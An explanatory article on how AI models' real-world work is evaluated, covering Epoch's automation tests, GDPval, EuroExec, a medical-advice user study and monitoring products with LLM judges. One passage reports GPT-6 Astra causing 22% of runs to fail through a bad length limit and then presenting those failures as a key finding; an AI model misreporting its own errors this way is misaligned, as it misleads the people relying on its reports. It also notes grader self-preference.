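In October 2026 Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

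Epoch scored the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

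In another round of tests, on newer models, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 on the index (169 to 166), but the two tied on Epoch's October tasks. With so few tasks, one or two unusual results could explain the mismatch.

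### What went wrong in the work

The models did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' output, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still designed a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

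In research planning, the models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. Open-weight models struggled even with clearly defined work.

### Grading one's own organisation's tasks

Epoch's staff can judge well whether Epoch could use an output, because they know the house style and the purpose of each task, which outside graders would have to guess. But they may mark down a chart that another organisation would publish, and tasks from an AI research group are weak evidence of how well models do accounting or nursing work.

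Epoch also dropped the task of making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense in a test meant to track progress, but it means that a score of zero on the remaining tasks understates how much of Epoch's work AI can already do.

Employees' own first drafts may not meet the employee standard. The researcher in the February test noted that he usually gets many helpful comments on his articles, whereas the models in October had a single attempt. Blind grading of new employees' first attempts would show how strict the standard is, as the human patches did in METR's study of code.

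Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65% does not mean a model is 65% of the way to automating the work. A model may meet the easy criteria and miss the hard ones, and a person still has to find and fix every mistake.

### Professional tasks beyond one organisation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covers many more jobs and gives much more favourable results. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, from legal analysis to sales forecasts. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

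The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by February 2026.

The Remote Labor Index uses a similar standard, but agents score much lower on it. Human evaluators decide whether an agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder reports that when the index launched, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the 240 projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 16.1%, about twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%.

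People graded both benchmarks, so a lenient AI judge can't explain the difference between 47.6% and 2.5%. The evaluators and models differed too, but the difference in tasks probably matters most. The freelance projects include architecture, animation and 3D design. GDPval's tasks come with precise instructions and leave out work that depends on talking to other people or using proprietary software.

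In a further experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

A model's standing can also vary by field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but gave it a poor rating for software engineering.

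### Usable work and time saved

A model's output can be useful even if it loses to an expert's. When other professionals reviewed the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, and thought the model's work was better than the expert's in 23% of cases.

Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which models never had more than a 50% chance of producing work that graders would call "superior", however much time they had. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what standard the work had to meet.

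Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model once, checking the result and redoing the task if necessary:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

On average, a professional takes 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes to review GPT-5's output. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and has a win rate of 39%. If the professional has to do the task in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The professional is then 1.12 times as fast as without GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as a person.

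By this formula, a model as quick as GPT-5 saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would slow the professional down. The formula underestimates a model's benefit by assuming that the professional redoes every losing output from scratch, but overestimates it by leaving out the consequences of serious mistakes.

### GDPval's automated grader

Each expert comparison took more than an hour, so OpenAI also built a cheaper grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If one grader chose a winner and the other called a tie, that counted as half an agreement.

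The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less often than experts agreed with each other, but neither figure corrects for chance. The experts usually preferred the human's work, and win rates for the four OpenAI models in the time estimates averaged 29%. A program that always chose the human's work would therefore have agreed with the experts roughly 70% of the time on those models, while giving every model a win rate of zero. The automated grader may be far better than such a program at telling good work from bad, but its agreement rate is not evidence that it is.

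The grader agreed with experts less often when it assessed capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with self-preference. Experts also agreed with each other less about the stronger models, whose work is harder to tell from a human's. But the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on other companies' models, so harder comparisons may not fully explain the lower agreement. Nor does lower agreement show whether the grader was too generous to OpenAI's models or too harsh.

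Some errors came from limits on what the grader could open and run. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader had no internet access, could run only Python, or had trouble with sounds other than speech. Missing fonts also changed how some of the human experts' documents looked, which could unfairly lower their grades.

OpenAI still recommends expert comparison and doesn't consider its grader a full substitute for it. GDPval-AA, another version of the benchmark, gets its scores from a judge. The 65.7% figure is for OpenAI's grader, so it isn't evidence that GDPval-AA ranks models as experts would. Testing that would require comparing GDPval-AA's judge with experts on the same outputs.

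### EuroExec's experts and AI judge

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for business decisions in *EuroExec*. At the company Sovrano AI, they had 47 experts write 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. A question about dismissing staff in Germany, for example, might require a plan that involves the works council. Six models answered the questions, and two experts graded each answer, which took more than 4,000 hours. The experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five general qualities, checked it against a list of requirements for that question, and ranked the answers.

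DeepSeek v4-Pro then graded the answers in the same three ways. The table compares its average scores with the experts'.

| Model | General score, experts | General score, judge | Checklist, experts | Checklist, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
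| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, but it got the gaps between them wrong. On the general score, it overrated the top three models and underrated the bottom three, so the gap between first and last grew from 1.10 points to 1.82. On the checklist, it gave every model a lower score than the experts did, but Fable 5's was only slightly lower, so that model's lead over GPT-5.5 grew from 3.5 points to 9.9.

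A company could have relied on the judge to choose the best of these models, but not to decide whether any of them was good enough. EuroExec counts a question as solved if the answer has a general score of at least 3 and meets at least 60% of the checklist, so a judge that is too strict on the checklist could turn many passes into failures.

On individual questions, the judge's rankings matched an expert's better than two experts' rankings matched each other. Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are, was 0.47 to 0.51 between the judge and an individual expert, depending on the grading method, and 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts. Arnal and colleagues dismiss the judge's advantage as an artefact of its more widely spread scores.

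That explanation is incomplete, because stretching scores without changing their order leaves tau the same. The judge may have been more consistent than a single expert. It may also have ranked the models in nearly the same order every time, which would match the experts fairly often, but not on questions where a usually weaker model gave the best answer. The study tested only one judge, and others might behave differently.

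### How far EuroExec's models fell short

Experts graded Fable 5 as solving 56.9% of the questions, and human-written answers as solving 92.4% of a sample of 33. This comparison favours the humans, because they had also written the checklists. The humans led by much less on the general score, 4.33 to 4.14, though the two averages cover different sets of questions. Independent experts who didn't know which answer was human ranked it first in 74% of cases, so the humans' advantage doesn't rest on the checklists alone.

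The questions were also deliberately hard. Before a question could enter the benchmark, its writer had to revise it until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist. This took about 30 attempts on average. The solve rates therefore don't show how often these models would fail in ordinary work.

### When members of the public ask for health advice

In all of these tests, the model received a complete question and an expert assessed the reply. People who use a chatbot for health advice have to decide what to tell it and how to interpret the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of use in a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK.

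Each participant read descriptions of everyday medical problems from a set of ten and imagined having the symptoms. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case, and four others had supplied the lists of relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the same cases directly to the models.

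| Model | Correct action, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversations with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone. Fewer than 34.5% of their final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right action. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which would put its rate at a little under half.

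Some of the loss occurred when people described the case in their own words. The table shows that the models then mentioned a relevant condition much less often than when they had the full text. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more symptoms later. A customer creates the same problem by asking the shop's bot for a refund deadline without giving the delivery date.

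Some correct suggestions from the conversations also didn't make it into people's final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models were partly at fault. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

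The drop in results for the course of action came from the interaction, which includes what users left out, how the models replied and which suggestions users believed. A faulty AI judge can't explain the drop, because the question was multiple choice and the doctors had agreed on the answers. The task was also the same for the models and the people.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

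Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions alone would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but these scores were largely unrelated to how people did with the same model on the same case. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

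The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. It read the case, talked to one of the three models and answered the same questions. In 300 simulated conversations, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results.

The simulation also poorly predicted which cases people would find difficult. Its scores for choosing a course of action were only weakly related to the human scores, and its scores for naming conditions showed no relationship to them. The simulated patients varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

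HealthBench could not have detected this problem either, because it grades replies to prepared conversations. Even a perfect judge would see the model's reply but not the user's decision.

### Newer models and a trial with medical students

Bean and colleagues collected the health study's data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now far behind the best available. Current models may ask better questions and give less contradictory advice. That could narrow the gap, but a higher exam score alone wouldn't show that the gap had narrowed.

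The participants were also describing imagined symptoms. People who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them less well. The cases involved common conditions, for which an ordinary web search works fairly well, so a chatbot might offer more help with rare ones.

A randomised trial with medical students had a much better result. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, compared with none of the others.

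Medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognise an implausible suggestion, which may explain why they benefited when the public did not. The harder cases also left more room for improvement. But the trial tested students on set cases, not in daily work with patients, so it doesn't show that a clinic would see the same gain. The two studies also can't separate the effect of medical training from the effects of newer models or different cases. Testing students and members of the public with the same current model and the same cases would help isolate the effect of training.

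## Using judges to monitor tools after release

After the shop releases its bot, a judge can grade real conversations every day. The questions come from customers, so the shop doesn't have to write test questions that resemble real use. But nobody has worked out the right answers in advance, and serious failures may be so rare that most of the conversations the judge flags are fine. The conversations also change as customers ask about new products and as new versions of the bot make different mistakes.

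A judge can become less accurate just because the models it grades improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained nine small judges on maths answers from older, weaker models. All nine were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from stronger models. Part of the drop may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes, but retraining on their answers improved every judge, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

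### When serious failures are rare

Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are bad, and the judge catches all 100 but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Staff then receive 2,098 flags, of which 1,998 are false, so the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only about 5%. The table shows how precision changes with the false alarm rate if the judge still catches every bad conversation.

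| Good conversations wrongly flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,998 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% |

The judge in the first row looks excellent by other measures. It grades 98% of conversations correctly, and its balanced accuracy is 99%.

Citation checkers have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of the references in submitted papers were bad, only 4% of the references GPT-5.1 flagged would be bad.

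Rare failures also make trends hard to read. If the number of bad conversations doubled to 200, the shop's flags would rise only from 2,098 to 2,196. A rise in the false alarm rate from 2% to 2.1% would have almost the same effect. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends checking a model's labels against human ones and correcting the measured rate once the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of that rate. The shop's false alarm rate is about 95% of its measured rate. In the paper's setting, false flags still have some value, because most of them are borderline material and few are harmless.

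### How MagicSchool reduced false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and student chatbots. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the company's monitoring system. The system has 21 evaluators, each a judge with a rubric for one kind of failure, such as flattery, factual errors or answers that break off early. It guides changes to the products, while a separate system alerts teachers to urgent problems as they happen.

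Over six months, the evaluators failed 140,000 of 2.5 million outputs. A second judge disagreed with 94% of those verdicts. The second judge may have been wrong in some cases, but analysts could not check so many flags, so the team made three changes:

1. **Panels of repeated runs.** The same judge grades an output up to five times, and the output reaches the main review list only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, which keeps the cost close to that of a single call. Outputs with split verdicts go on a separate list with lower priority.
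2. **A judge model for each evaluator.** The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most judgements about tone, writing and teaching, GPT-5.4 for many structural and mathematical checks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for one cheaper evaluator.
3. **Softer rubrics.** The new rubrics fail an output only for a clear and serious problem. The old flattery rubric failed any answer with three phrases of strong praise close together. The new one raises the number to five and also requires that the praise clearly crowds out the teaching.

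The team measured the effect using 2,482 invented prompts designed to be risky and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to them. It also wrote 570 cases of severe failure, 12 to 79 for each evaluator.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 answers | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that reviewers confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe cases caught by the weakest evaluator | 73.3% | 100% |

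False flags fell by 99%, from 3,978 to 45, and every evaluator caught all its severe cases. The reduction is so large that it is hard to explain away, but the 49% needs some context. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were truncated or malformed answers, many of which an ordinary program could probably find. Without the two evaluators for those problems, only 13 of 58 flags were real, or 22%. (A table caption also counts the 20 flags for incomplete answers as real. The text calls them false, which must be right, since counting them would bring the total to at least 50.)

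The before-and-after comparison is also uneven. People checked all 88 later flags, but the team used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier ones, so the figure of 24 may be too low. Some of the dismissed flags may also have been correct under the old, stricter rubrics. The team chose its final settings using the same 2,482 answers, so the results may be worse on new ones. Precision could be higher or lower on live traffic, because ordinary conversations contain fewer failures but may also cause fewer false alarms.

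Rohlfs and colleagues did not test each change separately, but their records suggest that the rubrics mattered most. In an early trial with three evaluators, requiring three failed runs, instead of one, reduced flags by only about 40%. If errors had been independent across runs, nearly all the false flags would have disappeared. The readability evaluator's flag rate fell from 11.3% to zero, even though it uses a single run.

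Requiring a unanimous fail makes sense only when false alarms are the main problem. If a judge has a 90% chance of catching a real failure on each independent run, all five runs will catch it only 59% of the time. For judges that pass almost everything, *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, instead recommends treating an output as suspect if even a few judges fail it.

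### Failures that the judge misses

The 570 severe cases show whether a softer rubric still catches obvious failures. In one case at MagicSchool, a student expressed distress while asking about schoolwork, and the AI responded only to the question. One draft of the student safety rubric passed this reply, so the team rejected the draft.

The evaluators caught all 570 cases, but they may still miss severe failures in real use. For an evaluator tested on only 12 cases, a perfect result is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%, even on cases of the same kind. The team also left out borderline failures and, for most evaluators, cases on which people and judges disagreed. Judges are most likely to miss those failures, so the test set is easier than real traffic.

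Finding missed failures in real traffic takes a lot of reading. If the shop's judge missed half of the 100 bad conversations, staff would have to read about 2,000 of the conversations it passed to expect to find one. If they read 3,000 and found none, up to about 1 in 1,000 could still be bad. Across the roughly 98,000 passed conversations, that would be up to about 98 missed failures, nearly all of the 100 bad conversations.

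Test cases can be made more realistic by adding failures to real conversations. Apollo Research (2026) takes real sessions with AI coding tools, has a model insert a chosen failure, and discards the results that look implausible. The correct verdict is known because the failure was chosen in advance. But a person still has to think of the failure first, so the shop would also need customers' complaints to learn about new ones, such as an invented returns address.

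### Why a score may not show what to change

Even an accurate score may not help a team improve its product. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models. The participants worked in fields such as healthcare, law and education, at organisations ranging from start-ups to very large companies. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers then coded the transcripts for common themes.

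Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. "Which dials do I change?" one participant asked. Some results were too vague to act on. One tester found a chatbot patronising, but the team could not tell whether to change its tone, persona or the length of its replies. Other results were precise but had many possible causes. If the shop's bot gives a wrong deadline, it may have retrieved an old policy, lacked the delivery date or misinterpreted its instructions, and the pass rate is the same in each case.

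Some teams had not decided how they would respond to a bad score. One participant asked whether her company would withdraw its product if too few answers were grounded in customers' documents, but nobody would answer her.

Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three remedies. Before building a component, a team should write down its most likely failure, how to detect it and what to adjust. Experts should explain why outputs fail, and the team should record their explanations. When something goes wrong, the team should change one thing at a time and measure the result. The remedies come partly from teams in the study that had made progress, but nobody tested whether the remedies work. Changing one thing at a time can also miss problems that arise only from a combination of settings.

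The study relied on participants' own accounts, and only three participants used language models as judges, so it describes a problem with evaluating these products in general. Judges that each check for one specific failure, as MagicSchool's do, may help a little, since a result such as "the answer broke off early" suggests where to look.

### Ratings, edits, repeat use and experiments

Users' behaviour can reveal problems that a judge misses, but every signal has its own flaws.

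| Signal | What it can reveal | Main flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the user liked the reply | Few people respond, and they give no reason |
| Follow-up messages | What went wrong, in the user's words | The user may be mistaken or have unusual needs |
| Edits | Which parts the user changed | People miss errors and make changes for taste |
| Repeat use | Whether people still find the tool worthwhile | It changes slowly and has many other causes |
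| Controlled experiments | Whether a change caused a better outcome | They need many users and a good choice of outcome |

Few users give ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1% to 3%, and notes that asking for ratings too often can make people less satisfied. In a developer tool that *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied, users rated only 0.6% of interactions, but expressed feeling in about 8% of conversations. Ratings can also miss the most serious errors. A customer who is wrongly told that the deadline is 31 March may thank the bot and give up on the refund.

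Follow-up messages contain more detail, but researchers disagree about how useful they are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of users' feedback improved models' results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that judges fail to recognise some of the improvements from user feedback.

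The researchers had two models revise answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. The researchers then looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the complaint and the other did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and preferred the one that fixed the complaint in only 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

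Those two percentages are uncertain because a judge also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and on real conversations its agreement with a human check was low (a kappa of 0.24). Gemini could also call a tie, so it did not necessarily prefer the worse answer in the remaining cases. The evidence is stronger for errors the researchers planted, where the kappa was 0.81. On these errors, Gemini preferred the fixed answer 54.6% of the time for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller.

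A judge can usually tell whether a search result is about the search term, but topical relevance is only part of what people want. Someone who searches a social network for a new car may be looking for jokes about it, and shoppers may prefer plain black clothes to colourful ones that match the search equally well. A judge won't take such preferences into account unless someone finds them in users' behaviour and adds them to the prompt. Using a judge to extend human labels to similar searches, or to warn of a drop in quality, is safer than using it to grade a new kind of search that nobody has labelled. Clicks reflect more of what people want, but people also click on misleading headlines.

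Controlled experiments test the effect on users directly. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service that used judges to check its explanations of why it recommended a title. The developers considered good judge scores necessary but not sufficient, so they ran a five-week experiment with tens of millions of members. The explanations increased the number of sessions in which people found something to watch by 0.3%. The experiment compared showing explanations with showing none, so it doesn't show that higher judge scores produce larger benefits.

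Sometimes the two measures move in opposite directions. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a social chatbot, one version won more than 70% of comparisons according to a grader trained on user conversations, but engagement fell when the version went live. That version had started using far too many emojis. Engagement is also an imperfect measure, since people may chat for longer without being better off.

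A team that wants to skip some experiments needs to know whether changes in the judge's score predict changes in the live outcome. Schultzberg (2026) tested this in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, using 183 experiments with news headlines. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After correction for noise, changes in its ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done better, since a clear headline is not necessarily a tempting one.

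A judge's error rates can differ between two versions of one bot, as they can between rival bots, so a real improvement can look like a decline. In Schultzberg's example, a change raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones from the old version, so that version scores 58.55%. If the judge still passes 5% of bad replies from the new version but only 87% of good ones, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar, the score falls to 58.3%.

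Checking a judge's predictions against past experiments can mislead too. Published collections of website tests contain mostly successful changes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) estimates that a judge can therefore predict 75% to 85% of the winners just by always choosing the changed page. If a team starts releasing changes based only on the judge's predictions, it stops learning whether they are still accurate. Schultzberg recommends still running experiments on a random sample of those changes.

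### When the judge itself changes

At MagicSchool, the share of answers that passed the factual accuracy check once fell from 97% to 11% in a single day because the supplier of the judge model had upgraded it, although the products were no worse. Changing a prompt, rubric or pass mark can also move a score. *Dear Algo* (2026) therefore treats these and the judge model as parts of one instrument, which needs checking again whenever any part changes.

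A fixed set of human-graded outputs can show whether the judge has changed. The shop can keep the 200 replies its staff graded earlier, of which the judge passed 174, and have the current judge grade them again each month. The table shows two possible explanations for the same fall in the live score.

| | Fixed replies passed | Live replies passed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 174 of 200 (87%) | 84% | |
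| This month, first case | 158 of 200 (79%) | 76% | The judge became stricter |
| This month, second case | 174 of 200 (87%) | 76% | The bot or the customers' questions changed |

Totals can hide changes that cancel out, so the shop should also compare the individual verdicts. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found several kinds of change when they upgraded three judges that scored research proposals:

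- **The scores shifted.** Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. If the order of the items stays the same, a team can adjust for this kind of change.
- **The order changed.** If the new judge ranks items differently, no adjustment to the old scores can reproduce its ranking, so the team has to regrade the old items.
- **The scores stopped distinguishing between items.** Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different explanation for each. A team should not use such a judge.

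The problem with Mistral did not appear when the same model graded code reviews, so a judge can fail on one task and work on another. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls are enough to tell which kind of change has occurred. But the fixed items have to resemble the live ones. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the 48 proposals Zhang and Yang set aside for this check, but only 0.11 stricter on 220 others, a difference that could be due to chance.

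A team that monitors continuously also has to avoid false alarms about the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a common statistical test after every new grade to compare recent results with a baseline. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed, because each repetition added another chance of error.

Li's alternative keeps a running total that starts at 1. Each time the judge regrades one of the fixed items, the total is updated:

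new total = old total × (1 + stake × (usual gap − current gap))

The gap is the difference between the judge's score and the human one, and the method sets the stake from earlier results. This version detects a stricter judge, and reversing the subtraction detects a more lenient one. If the judge hasn't changed, the total doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks. Li tracked five criteria in both directions and required a total of 100 before raising an alarm, which kept the overall false-alarm risk at or below 10%.

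The method detects a change of judge more reliably with more fixed items and more frequent regrading. When Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, most scores rose slightly, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 fixed items and one regraded for every five live items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 live items. With 50 fixed items and one regraded for every twenty live items, it detected the change in only 4 runs.

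Li also gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores and made the product look worse. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The product had also become worse in half of those runs, but the method can identify only one cause, so a team that has fixed its judge still needs to check the product.

The human grades can also go out of date. If the shop shortens its refund period to 14 days, a reply that staff once marked correct may now be wrong. Staff then have to regrade the fixed set of replies under the new policy, and the shop should run the judge on them to set a new baseline before comparing more monthly scores.
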